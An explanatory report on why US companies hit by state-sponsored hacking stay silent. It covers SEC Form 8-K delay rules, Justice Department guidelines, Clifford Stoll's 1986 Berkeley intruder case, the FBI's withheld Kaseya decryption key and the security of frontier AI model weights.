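# Government requests to delay or withhold disclosure of state-sponsored intrusions

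## Who a hacked company has to tell, and four ways it comes to say nothing

In the United States, a company hacked by a foreign government sometimes says nothing about it for weeks or months because officials have asked for time. The practice goes back at least to the 1980s and has involved laboratories, telephone companies and makers of network equipment. It now matters for the companies that train the most capable AI models, because their most valuable asset is a file that a spy can copy. A company's silence may have legal backing, follow only a phone call from officials, or simply be the company's own preference.

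A state-sponsored intrusion is unauthorized access to a computer system by people working for, or directed by, a government. Intruders do not identify their sponsor, so investigators have to infer it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, detected a campaign in which attackers used its Claude Code tool to try to break into roughly thirty organizations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. CyberScoop reported that the company cited infrastructure and habits that overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and a list of targets that fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.

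Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, but spies try to stay hidden, so espionage usually takes longer to discover. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days between entry and discovery for all the intrusions the firm investigated in 2025, and 122 days for espionage. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy tool, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep their network logs for only 90 days, so they may never establish how such an intruder got in or what data was stolen.

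Companies often learn from someone else that they have been hacked. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, an outside party told the victim 34% of the time, the attackers did so 14% of the time, and the victim found the evidence itself in the other 52%. These figures cover all kinds of intrusion, and "outside party" includes security firms and business partners as well as the FBI. In the Claude Code campaign, the outside party was Anthropic, which alerted the authorities and contacted the affected organizations, according to The Record. Government agencies are well placed to detect intrusions because intruders tend to run many operations through the same rented servers. An agency watching one of those servers can see stolen data arriving from companies that don't know they have lost it. By the time an FBI agent calls a company, the bureau may already have an open investigation and a source to protect,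 so the agent may use the same call to ask the company to keep the intrusion quiet.

### The agencies and the audiences

Five federal agencies recur in these cases. The FBI investigates intrusions and wants to identify the people behind them, which can mean watching them at work for a while. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, wants evidence that will support criminal charges, and its head, the Attorney General, can let a listed company delay telling investors. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wants technical details quickly so that it can warn the next likely victims. A 2022 law called CIRCIA will require many companies to supply those details once its rule takes effect. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, wants to keep other governments from learning what it can see. The SEC, which regulates the securities markets, wants investors to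 get important news promptly. These aims easily conflict, because an SEC filing that informs investors can also alert the intruder.

"Telling people" about an intrusion can mean any of three separate acts. The first is public disclosure, which means telling investors or the general public. The main federal duty to do this falls on registrants, the companies that must file reports with the SEC. It covers only material incidents, which are those important enough that a reasonable investor would want to know about them before deciding to buy, sell or vote.

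Notice to affected customers follows different rules. All fifty states require companies to notify people when someone steals their personal information, such as Social Security numbers, and healthcare organizations have a similar duty under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. These laws apply based on the type of data taken. A company that loses a million patients' records must write to all of those patients, and the news will be out within days, but it may not have to notify anyone if it loses only its own engineering drawings.

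A confidential report goes to a government agency that does not publish it. Defense contractors, for example, report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense under a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. A contractor can fully meet that obligation without telling its customers or shareholders.

These duties leave gaps. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies turbine designs from a privately owned engineering firm with no government contracts. The firm has no SEC filings to make and has lost no personal data. Unless a contract or an industry rule requires it to disclose the theft, it may not have to tell anyone.

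### Four kinds of silence

When a company does keep quiet about a state-sponsored intrusion, four different things may be holding it back.

| Silence | What holds the company back | Example | If it speaks anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | A nondisclosure order or another legal command not to reveal specified information | An engineer with a security clearance learns in a classified briefing which foreign service broke in, and may not repeat it | A penalty, such as prosecution or loss of the clearance |
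| Requested | A delay request from an official, which has no force of law by itself | An FBI agent asks a company to hold its press release for two weeks while agents watch the intruder | No legal penalty, though relations with the agency may suffer |
| Permitted | A rule that suspends a duty to disclose | AT&T in 2024 postponed its filing to investors after the Justice Department made a delay determination, the written finding that such a postponement requires | No penalty, because permission to wait does not forbid speaking |
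| Chosen | The company's own judgment, where no duty exists | A privately owned software firm finds that an intruder copied its source code, repairs its network and moves on | No penalty, though customers may leave |

All four look the same from outside, because there is no filing, letter or press release to examine. Companies' later explanations often don't help much. A company that says it waited because law enforcement asked it to may mean that an agent made an informal request, or that a formal finding suspended a legal duty. Most state breach-notice laws blur this distinction further, because they let a company delay its letters while a law-enforcement agency says that notice would impede an investigation. A request that would otherwise have no legal effect then suspends a duty.

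A company may also stay silent about one intrusion for several reasons at once. A delay determination lets a listed company put off telling its investors, but the company still decides whether to do so. The FBI may have asked the same company not to notify its customers, and two of its employees may know the intruder's identity from a classified briefing and be barred from telling their own chief executive. A company may also feel unable to refuse an FBI request because it needs the bureau's help, while one that fears publicity has reason to present its own choice as deference to investigators.

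Some victims say nothing because they have not noticed the intrusion. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect AI models from theft, and many of the national-security specialists among them said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This claim rests on testimony rather than a count, and it does not separate victims under orders to stay silent from those that preferred silence or never found out. The Claude Code campaign raises the same problem on a small scale. Anthropic described the targets only by type, as large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, so outsiders cannot tell from its account which of them the attackers penetrated or why any of those kept quiet.

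### What a thief gets with a model's weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which adjusts them over enormous quantities of text and other data until the model performs well. The finished weights contain everything the training achieved, and they are expensive to produce. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and computing power to run it. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent for about every 750 words. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

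Most breach disclosure rules and practices were developed for customer records, and they suit model weights poorly. In both cases the thief takes a copy and the owner keeps the original. But the theft of records often comes to light when criminals use them, for example when cardholders report strange charges to their bank. A foreign government can run a stolen model on its own computers without affecting the developer's service. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that an advanced intruder could copy weights and leave without altering the original file, so the theft might never be discovered.

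Weights also don't contain the kind of customer account details that breach-notice laws cover, so their theft alone doesn't require the developer to notify any individuals. Apart from a few recent AI laws, the only remaining duties are any the developer has to investors and government agencies.

The owner also cannot repair the loss. A bank can cancel a card number and a company can reset its passwords, but a developer cannot disable a copy of its model running on someone else's machines. RAND knew of at least one, and perhaps two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best at the time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither was a known state theft. Both leaks became public almost at once because people shared the files online, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do.

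The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender somewhat, because they run to terabytes and take time to move. A single terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the hardware caps the outflow at one megabit per second, the same copy takes about three months, which gives a security team a fair chance of noticing. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful, but others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

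### RAND's five levels and the December 2026 reviews

RAND sorted defenses for weights into five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
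| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted software access to the weights, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

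Ordinary state espionage first appears at level 4. RAND's level 4 attackers can mount such operations more than a hundred times a year, so a company at level 3 is exposed to a foreign service's regular work as well as its rare, most ambitious projects. The experts disagreed about the upper levels. A few thought the level 3 measures would suffice against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best state operations.

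On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). Two unnamed people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper the rating (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the White House National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect themselves, supported it, telling the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

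Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection has some weight, because it is hard to judge from outside much of what separates one level from the next, such as who can reach the weights and through how many independent barriers. It does less to rebut the broader finding, because Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026, as Faisal relates, described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that bar. The public evidence on OpenAI is thinner, consisting of Rosen's judgment and the accounts of the two unnamed people. None of this coverage reports a theft of weights from either company.

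Rosen's remedies for closing the gap include cutting systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees reach sensitive material, but both can slow the companies' development of new models, Mehta explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

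RAND judged in 2024 that level 5, the top of the scale, was not yet achievable and that companies would likely need help from the national-security community to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements. Rosen also wants the government more involved and argues that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments. Employees who receive such assessments must by law keep what they learn secret.

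## The Berkeley intruder of 1986 and the reasons for leaving a spy undisturbed

No such law applied to Clifford Stoll, an astronomer without a security clearance who helped run the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. The laboratory did no classified research. In August 1986 its staff found an intruder on one of the computers. They watched him for about ten months instead of shutting him out, and told very few people. In *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988), Stoll explained their reasons in unusual detail.

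Someone had created an account with no billing address, and the laboratory's accounting program could not balance its books. Interviewed for C-SPAN's *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), Stoll put the discrepancy at 75 cents. He thought such a small error deserved a closer look because large errors usually have simple causes. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the NSA, reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of its machines. The staff deleted the account, but the intruder returned and used a flaw in a text editor to gain system manager privileges.

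The laboratory's managers doubted that fixing the flaw and changing every password would keep the intruder out, because they had hundreds of networked computers and he might have left hidden ways back in. He could also reach the military's network by other routes, and then nobody at Berkeley would see what he did there. So the staff let him keep his access and attached printers to the incoming lines to record every keystroke. The printers were outside the computer, where he could not detect them. An alarm paged an operator whenever the intruder logged in, and the operator could disconnect him if he started deleting files, or spoil a sensitive download by adding noise to the line.

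The surveillance depended on the intruder not knowing about it. He searched other people's email for signs that someone had noticed him, and he logged off quickly if he saw a system manager online. The staff therefore discussed him only in person or by telephone, and planted a few false emails to reassure him.

The printouts showed that he was using the laboratory to reach other computers, mostly those of military bases and defense contractors, and cared little about Berkeley's own files. He tried about 450 computers and got into more than 30. Once inside, he searched for words such as "nuclear", "norad" and "sdi" (the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program). Most of what he found was already public, but he did get abstracts of Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe.

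Tracing him took most of the year. The trail led first to a port in nearby Oakland belonging to Tymnet, a commercial data network. With a court order and the telephone company's help, the staff followed it to a defense contractor in Virginia, whose modems let callers dial out again. The contractor's phone bills listed hundreds of short calls around the country and showed that the attacks had begun many months before Berkeley noticed. When the contractor closed that route, the intruder came in by another, which Tymnet traced to West Germany.

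To trace the call to the intruder's telephone, technicians needed him to stay connected longer than he usually did. The staff wrote files about a fictitious missile-defense project, filled them with government jargon, and set an alarm on them. He spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for technicians to complete the trace. In the files, the staff had also invented a secretary who could send further documents by mail. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to her, asking to join the mailing list and requesting classified information.

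Stoll would not say in 1988 whether the intrusion was espionage. By the time of the C-SPAN interview, he could name the intruder as Markus Hess, a 26-year-old programmer whom the German authorities had arrested and indicted for espionage. According to Stoll, Hess sold the Soviet Union what he took, apparently through the KGB, for $20,000 to $30,000 a year.

### Who wanted quiet, and why

The FBI was not interested in the case at first. When Stoll called its Oakland office, the agent asked how much money he had lost. Stoll said seventy-five cents, and the agent told him to change his password. A local prosecutor took him more seriously and obtained the warrant to trace the calls. The FBI became much more interested later, as new computer-crime laws gave it grounds to prosecute.

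The Department of Energy, which funded the laboratory, wanted the problem to end. In Mckeeman's interview *Cliff Stoll tells all* (1992), Stoll said officials there told him that he knew how to keep the intruder out, that he would probably never catch anyone, and that Congress would investigate if it found out. The CIA reacted at once when he called about a printout showing the intruder collecting names from one of its computers, but it offered no money. The NSA asked him many questions and told him nothing in return.

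The FBI, the CIA and the NSA did agree on secrecy. Stoll told C-SPAN that for a year they kept telling him, "Don't say a thing publicly." These were requests, and he had no security clearance that would have made them legally binding. The laboratory's silence was partly its own choice, since it had other reasons for secrecy and had acted on them before the agencies took much interest. Secrecy also suited the Energy Department, which wanted to avoid embarrassment, and the investigators, who wanted to catch a spy.

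The story became public through a leak to the *New York Times*. Stoll published his paper in May 1988, while the FBI and its German counterpart were still investigating, and left out some details for their sake.

### What an agency gains by watching

Officials who work in counterintelligence, the detection and frustration of foreign spies, have several reasons to leave an intruder alone for a while. The simplest is to trace him. An intruder hides behind a chain of other people's computers, and each may belong to a different company or country, whose technicians often have to trace the connection while it is live. If the victim shuts him out, or he reads a press release about the intrusion, he stops connecting and the trace can go no further.

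Watching a spy also shows what his employers want to find out, because his search terms reflect their questions. An agency can use those terms to guess what a foreign government doesn't yet know. Stoll suggested refining this method by planting several kinds of bait, such as games, financial data and military news, to see which the intruder opens.

One victim's records can lead investigators to others. Berkeley's printouts recorded the intruder's targets as he tried them, and the Virginia contractor's phone bills added dates and places that Berkeley had missed. When intruders later broke into Rome Laboratory, a military research center, Air Force investigators monitored their traffic in real time to learn how far their access extended and to identify every victim, according to testimony in the U.S. Congress' *1996 Congressional Hearings*. In a written statement to the U.S. House of Representatives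 in September 2021, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that evidence from one victim helps the bureau notify other victims and companies that the same attackers may target next.

An intruder who doesn't suspect he is being watched will also take false material, which can waste his employers' time, mislead them, or help investigators trace where stolen files go. From the letter to the fictitious secretary, investigators learned that the contents of Berkeley's files had passed from a reader in Germany to somebody in the United States. Once the victim announces the intrusion, the spy's employers have reason to doubt everything he stole.

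Police preparing an arrest or seizure need secrecy until the last moment, because suspects who are warned can flee and wipe their machines. Police may also need to act in several countries on the same morning. The prospect of arrests is a weaker reason for silence when the intruders are government officers working from their own capital, where American agents cannot reach them.

The remaining reason is to protect whoever revealed the intrusion. The best public example is a Dutch operation. In the summer of 2014, according to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, broke into the network of a university building near Red Square where the Russian state hacking group Cozy Bear worked. The Dutch could follow what the group did on its computers. They also took over a security camera in the hallway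 and compared its pictures of visitors with those of known Russian spies.

That November the group got into the unclassified part of the State Department's network. The Dutch warned the NSA and told it which servers the Russians were using to control the malware they had planted. For 24 hours the Americans kept cutting off those servers and the Russians kept trying new ones, without realizing that anyone was watching them from inside their own network. If the State Department had announced how it knew where the servers were, the Russians would have searched their network and closed the hole. One American source told the newspaper that Russian officers searched the internet for news of an attack just before launching it, so they would probably have seen such an announcement. A company can also give a source away by accident if it reports a break-in two days after it happened, with no obvious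 way of having noticed it, because the intruder may suspect an informant.

The Dutch case also shows the limits of this reason. The Americans fought the intruders openly inside the network, and the Dutch were still watching when Cozy Bear attacked the Democratic Party the following year. Protecting the Dutch source meant concealing how the Americans knew about the State Department intrusion, which requires less secrecy than concealing the intrusion itself.

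American officials later revealed to the *Washington Post* that a Western ally had hacked both the Russians' computers and their cameras, The Independent reported. The Dutch services were furious and became more cautious about sharing intelligence. De Volkskrant did not link the leaks to the end of the operation, which lasted between 1 and 2.5 years. It noted that even a new firewall can cut off such access. The newspaper's account relies on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD did not respond to the account, and the Dutch interior minister declined to address it, the Associated Press reported.

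Several of these reasons reappear among the categories of risk for which the Justice Department will let a listed company delay its disclosure.

### When the harm overtakes the gain

The longer defenders watch an intruder, the longer other people go without a warning. Stoll worried about this at the time and asked whether the laboratory had become a party to the attacks launched through its computers. Before Berkeley detected him, the intruder had entered a machine controlling a medical experiment, and he could have badly injured a patient.

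The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Silence pays while

*V* > *H*

where *V* is the value of what the next week of watching will bring, and *H* is the extra harm that people will suffer during that week because nobody warned them. Both terms look forward. What the watchers have already learned does not justify another week, however useful it was.

Suppose an intruder has broken into a group of companies. In the first week, agents find several more victims and a server he depends on, but in later weeks they mostly confirm what they already know. Meanwhile, the intrusion spreads, so he does more harm each week. The amounts below are invented.

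| Week | Value of watching (*V*) | Harm to those left unwarned (*H*) | Net gain that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| 2 | $1.2 million | $0.7 million | +$0.5 million |
| 3 | $0.6 million | $0.9 million | –$0.3 million |
| 4 | $0.3 million | $1.1 million | –$0.8 million |

The agents should stop after the second week, when they are $2.0 million ahead. If they continue to the fourth, they finish only $0.9 million ahead. A reviewer who added up the whole month would find $4.1 million of value against $3.2 million of harm, and might well call the operation a success even though its second half lost $1.1 million.

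In practice nobody can fill in such a table with confidence, and people who know one column rarely know the other. An agency can judge what it hopes to learn, but outsiders suffer the losses, such as the telephone users whose data Chinese hackers reached in the Salt Typhoon campaign. Since the agency gets most of the benefit and little of the harm, it will tend to watch for too long.

Private warnings can reduce the harm without ending the surveillance. Berkeley's staff usually called the managers of the computers that the intruder attacked, and most of those managers locked him out immediately. He still trusted Berkeley. Stoll wrote that, from the intruder's point of view, almost everyone except the laboratory had detected him.

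### The Kaseya decryption key

In 2021 the FBI faced this trade-off in a criminal case whose victims described their losses publicly. The attack was also public, but the FBI kept a remedy secret. On July 2 a Russia-based ransomware gang called REvil encrypted the files of companies that used software from Kaseya, a Florida firm. Most of the 54 direct victims ran computer systems for other businesses, so the damage spread to between 800 and 1,500 companies, according to a letter to the FBI from the leaders of the House Oversight Committee (2021).

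The FBI soon got into REvil's servers and took the key that would unlock the victims' files. It withheld the key, with the agreement of other agencies, partly because it was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to alert the gang, according to the *Washington Post* report quoted in Schneier's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key* (2021). REvil went offline on July 13, before the FBI could act and without US government intervention. The FBI gave Kaseya the key on July 21, Sims wrote in *The FBI withheld a decryption key for weeks to run an operation*.

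Analysts estimated that releasing the key earlier could have saved the victims, which included schools and hospitals, millions of dollars. Without the key, JustTech, a Maryland company with about 120 affected clients, had to rebuild those clients' systems. In CRN's *FBI Delayed Helping Kaseya Ransomware Victims For Weeks*, its owner said that his staff worked 18-hour shifts for more than a month and that clients cried as they asked him whether their businesses would survive. However, a government assessment found the damage less severe than officials had feared, and many victims restored their files from backups.

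An unnamed source described the government's reasoning to the *Post* in terms close to the inequality. Sims quoted the source as saying that officials weigh how many victims a key could help against "a potential longer-term operation in disrupting an ecosystem".

Wray defended the delay before a U.S. Senate committee on September 21. He said a key needs testing and engineers have to build a tool before victims can use it. He added that the FBI makes such decisions jointly with CISA and other agencies, and that "maximizing impact is always the goal". When the chairman asked whether the key had simply not been ready, Wray said he could not discuss an open investigation.

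The next day Representative Jim Langevin compared the FBI to police who keep firefighters out of a burning building to preserve evidence of arson. According to SC Media's *Langevin to FBI*, Wray answered that the bureau had to make sure it was supplying water with no trace of gasoline in it. A faulty decryption tool can ruin the files it is supposed to recover. But Fabian Wosar of Emsisoft, the security firm that turned the key into a working tool, told reporters that testing it took under ten minutes and would have taken about four hours at worst. Emsisoft had the tool ready a day after Kaseya received the key.

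The FBI's decision is easier to defend for the days before July 13 than for the days after. An operation that may fail is worth its benefit multiplied by its chance of success. If breaking up REvil would have spared future victims $20 million, to take another invented figure, and the plan had a one-in-four chance of working, it was worth $5 million. Waiting made sense if it cost the existing victims less than that. The plan lost most of its value when the gang disappeared, yet the victims waited eight more days. Only the need for testing could justify that delay, and Wosar's estimate accounts for only a few hours of it.

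REvil reappeared in September and claimed new victims. The U.S. Department of Justice later announced the arrest of a Ukrainian man over the Kaseya attack. The arrest supports the FBI's decision to withhold the key only if withholding it helped investigators find him.

The FBI handled another gang, the Hive ransomware group, differently. It hid inside Hive's servers for months while passing decryption keys to victims, which prevented $130 million in ransom payments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Hive ransomware group* (2023). After the Kaseya attack, an executive at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had argued that there were ways to help victims "and also not blow the operation", according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Questions FBI's Tight-Lipped Ransomware Tactics*.

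### A file that needs copying only once

In all these cases the harm built up over time, so officials who watched for a week too long could still prevent the next week's losses. But a spy who is after an AI model's weights needs to copy them only once, and he may do little damage before he has everything he came for.

Before the intruder takes a copy of the weights, the expected harm from one more day of watching is the chance of theft that day multiplied by the total loss. If losing the weights would cost $1 billion and the daily chance is 1%, each day of watching has an expected cost of $10 million, which is more than a day of observation is usually worth. This figure excludes any danger to the public from a hostile government's use of the model.

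Stoll's methods would reduce the risk somewhat. His operators could spoil a download in progress, and a cap on how fast data can leave would give a developer's staff more time to do the same. But the staff would have to watch every route by which data could leave. The Berkeley intruder created one account and left it unused for six months, and he made some break-ins by routes the Berkeley staff could not monitor, so they had to infer them. Decoy weights would also be harder to make than Stoll's decoy, which needed only a few pages of plausible jargon, because a thief can test stolen weights by running them.

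Once an intruder has copied a model's weights out of the network, neither watching him nor expelling him will undo the theft, though investigators may still learn who took the weights and where they went. An announcement would not undo it either, and because the largest loss has already happened, silence can even seem less harmful than before. The remaining harm is to others, including rival developers who may have the same intruder in their networks. Officials can warn those developers privately, as Stoll warned his neighbors, but that does not help members of the public who might want to prepare for a foreign government's use of the model.

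## How the Attorney General can delay a listed company's disclosure

Under a rule the SEC adopted in July 2023, listed companies must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material. They do so under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form companies file when something important happens between their regular reports. Paragraph (c) of that item lets a company wait if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing. A request from an FBI agent does not suspend the duty to disclose.

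### From discovery to filing

The four days run from the company's decision that the incident is material, which may come well after it discovers the intrusion. The SEC kept the general materiality test that the Supreme Court had set for all company news. It refused to set a dollar threshold, because harm to a company's reputation or competitiveness can matter to investors before anyone can measure it in dollars. A company in doubt should lean toward disclosure.

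The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", and it may leave the decision to its board, a committee or particular executives. The SEC expected most companies to need more than a day to gather the facts. Its examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a committee meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene and revising internal procedures to allow a longer assessment. A company also cannot wait until its investigation is complete. If intruders have taken a large quantity of especially important data, or reached what the company considers its "crown jewels", the company may already know enough to decide.

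The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact on the company. The SEC originally proposed requiring more, including whether the incident was ongoing, whether anyone had stolen data and whether the company had fixed the problem. It dropped those items after companies objected, though a company may still have to mention a theft if the theft makes the incident material. The company may leave out technical details of its systems, their weaknesses and its planned response if publishing them would hamper that response. The item doesn't expressly require the company to name the attacker. If the company doesn't yet know something the filing should contain, it has to say so and amend the filing within four business days of finding out.

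A company that misses the deadline breaks the SEC's rules, but the agency limited the consequences. The missed filing does not by itself count as fraud under the main antifraud rule, and the company can still use the short form to register new securities.

Many cases of espionage never reach the Attorney General. Materiality depends on the interests of shareholders, and a foreign intelligence service can learn a great deal from a few engineers' email without affecting the company's profits. If the company reasonably concludes that such an intrusion is immaterial, it does not have to file a Form 8-K, so an agency that wants the intrusion kept secret does not need the Attorney General to delay disclosure. The company can also talk to the government or warn other firms before it decides whether the incident is material. The SEC said that sharing information in this way does not by itself mean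 the company has found the incident material.

### Up to 120 days, counted from the filing deadline

The Attorney General can first delay disclosure for up to 30 days, and then for up to 30 more by finding that disclosure would still pose a substantial risk. A final delay of up to 60 days requires "extraordinary circumstances" and a substantial risk to national security, because the SEC considered public safety too weak a reason for so long a delay.

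These periods run from the day the filing was due. Suppose a company discovers an intruder on Monday, February 22, 2027, and takes 15 days to conclude that the intrusion is material. If the Attorney General grants every delay in full, the calendar looks like this.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, February 22 | The company discovers the intrusion | 0 |
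| Tuesday, March 9 | The company decides that the intrusion is material | 15 |
| Monday, March 15 | The filing is due, unless the Attorney General has notified the SEC of a delay | 21 |
| Wednesday, April 14 | The first 30-day delay ends | 51 |
| Friday, May 14 | The second 30-day delay ends | 81 |
| Tuesday, July 13 | The final 60-day delay ends, 120 days after the original deadline | 141 |
| Monday, July 19 | The company must file, if it has sought more time and not received it | 147 |

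Investors would learn of the intrusion almost five months after the company did. If the company had reasonably needed four more weeks to judge whether the intrusion was material, the 120 days would have ended on August 10. None of these dates depends on when the intruder first got in, which may be a year earlier if the intruder is a spy.

The last row of the calendar comes from the staff answers on Form 8-K that the SEC (2017) publishes and updates; those on delays date from December 2023. Under these answers, officials can't keep a company silent by leaving its request undecided. A company that asks for a first delay and hears nothing by the deadline must file on time, as it would after a refusal. A company that asks to extend a delay and hears nothing has four business days to file after the current delay ends. It also has four business days if the Attorney General decides during a delay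 that the danger has passed.

Beyond 120 days, the Attorney General can say that more time is necessary, but the SEC has to grant it through an exemptive order, which formally excuses a company from a rule. The order must meet the standards that the securities laws set for all such exemptions. *A one-person quorum* (Behar, October 2026) criticizes a procedural change that lets a single commissioner act for the whole SEC. If the change covers exemptive orders, one commissioner could extend the delay without a vote by the other commissioners.

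### When the announcement is the danger

The Justice Department explained how it would use this power in guidelines of December 12, 2023. Its main question is whether disclosing an incident would endanger the public or national security, not whether the incident itself is dangerous (Department of Justice, 2023). Hackers who get into a water company's control systems may endanger a whole city, but announcing the intrusion may make the city safer, because other water companies can then check their own systems. An intrusion at a small supplier may do little damage, yet announcing it could show the intruder that somebody had informed on him. The department expects cases like the second to be less common, and thinks most companies can describe an incident in general enough terms to be safe.

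The Justice Department's guidelines list three dangers that a company might recognize for itself. First, the intruder may have used a technique with no well-known defense, such as exploiting a software flaw that has no patch, and disclosure could lead to more attacks. Second, the affected system may hold information the government considers sensitive, such as defense research, and disclosure may leave that information or the system open to further attack. Third, the company may be repairing critical infrastructure, and the repair might fail if the intruder learned that the company knew about the intrusion.

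Government agencies are more likely to know about the other dangers. An announcement might expose a confidential source, national-security information or sensitive police information. The department considers this risk greater when the company learned of the intrusion only from an agency. In that case, an early filing may make the intruder suspect an informant. An announcement could also spoil an operation against the intruders, such as an arrest or the seizure of their servers. An agency may also know of repairs to critical infrastructure that the company has not heard about.

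The guidelines cover most of the reasons for leaving a spy undisturbed, but a wish to keep watching him does not qualify by itself. The agency has to connect it to a substantial risk, for instance by arguing that the filing would reveal a source. On paper, this is stricter than at Berkeley, where the FBI, the CIA and the NSA did not have to give Stoll any reason for their informal requests.

The Attorney General can also delay part of a disclosure. The guidelines give the example of a company that could safely disclose when an incident happened but not its nature or scope. Investors would learn from such a filing that something serious had happened, but the intruder would also learn that the company had noticed the intrusion. A partial delay is therefore useful when the danger comes from publishing details, such as those of an unpatched flaw, but it would be of little use to an agency that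 needs the intruder to believe he is still unobserved.

### The route through the FBI

A company that wants a delay has to contact the FBI, either directly or through another agency such as CISA, the Secret Service or the Department of Defense. On the FBI's online form, the company is asked when and where the incident occurred, whether anyone has identified or suspects a culprit, and whether it has requested a delay before. According to JD Supra's *DOJ, FBI, and SEC Provide Guidance For Delay Requests*, the company should also describe its earlier contacts with the government about the incident. The FBI may use all of this information in its investigations.

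The FBI writes up the company's account, searches its own records and consults other agencies that may have an interest. It then sends the request to the Justice Department with its assessment of the danger. The department alone decides whether to grant a delay and for how long, and the Attorney General can delegate the decision to other officials there. If the department grants a delay, it notifies the SEC in writing and tells the company.

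All of this has to happen before the filing is due. In the calendar above, the officials would have from March 9 to March 15, with a weekend in between. The department therefore urges companies to get in touch early, even well before they have decided whether an incident is material. Companies have little reason to fear that this will trigger the filing deadline, since the SEC staff confirmed that consulting the Justice Department does not make an incident material. But the FBI will deny a request if the company does not report immediately after deciding to disclose, according to the bureau's form. For a second delay, the company or agency should apply at least five business days before the first one ends, which here means by April 7.

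The SEC's staff appear to let the Justice Department judge whether a disclosure would be dangerous. After one company filed a Form 8-K that the department had delayed twice, the staff sent the company a public letter whose only comment was about whether the incident was material. Cooley's *Cybersecurity Form 8-Ks* noted that the staff did not question the delays.

### Why a delay is not an order

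Item 1.05(c) provides that a company "may delay" its filing. It does not forbid the company to disclose, even after the Attorney General has found that disclosure would be dangerous, though some other law might restrict what the company can reveal.

An agency that learns of an intrusion and wants disclosure delayed is supposed to find out what the company plans to publish and when, and whether it would agree to wait. The guidelines have the agency take its request to the Justice Department only if the company agrees. A request made over the company's objection would achieve little anyway, because the company would not have to use the delay.

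A company may agree to a delay reluctantly, since few executives would want to overrule a warning that an announcement could endanger lives. But it also has its own reasons to accept, because a delay postpones the fall in its share price, the questions from customers and the first lawsuits. AT&T in 2024 and F5 in 2025 later explained that the Justice Department had authorized their delays. Such an explanation shows that officials saw a danger in disclosure, but not whether the company or the government first wanted the delay.

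### What the company still owes investors

The delay covers only the disclosure that Item 1.05 requires. The SEC stressed that the laws against fraud and insider trading still apply, so an executive who knows about the intrusion can't sell shares before the public finds out. The SEC considered a special ban on trading by insiders between the materiality decision and the filing, but decided against it, partly because the gap would usually be only four business days. A full delay stretches that gap to about four months, which gives insiders far more time to trade illegally.

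The company also can't tell favored investors about the intrusion privately during the delay. Under Regulation FD, another SEC rule, a company that gives material information to an investor must generally give it to everyone. The company therefore can't fully answer a large shareholder who asks about its security.

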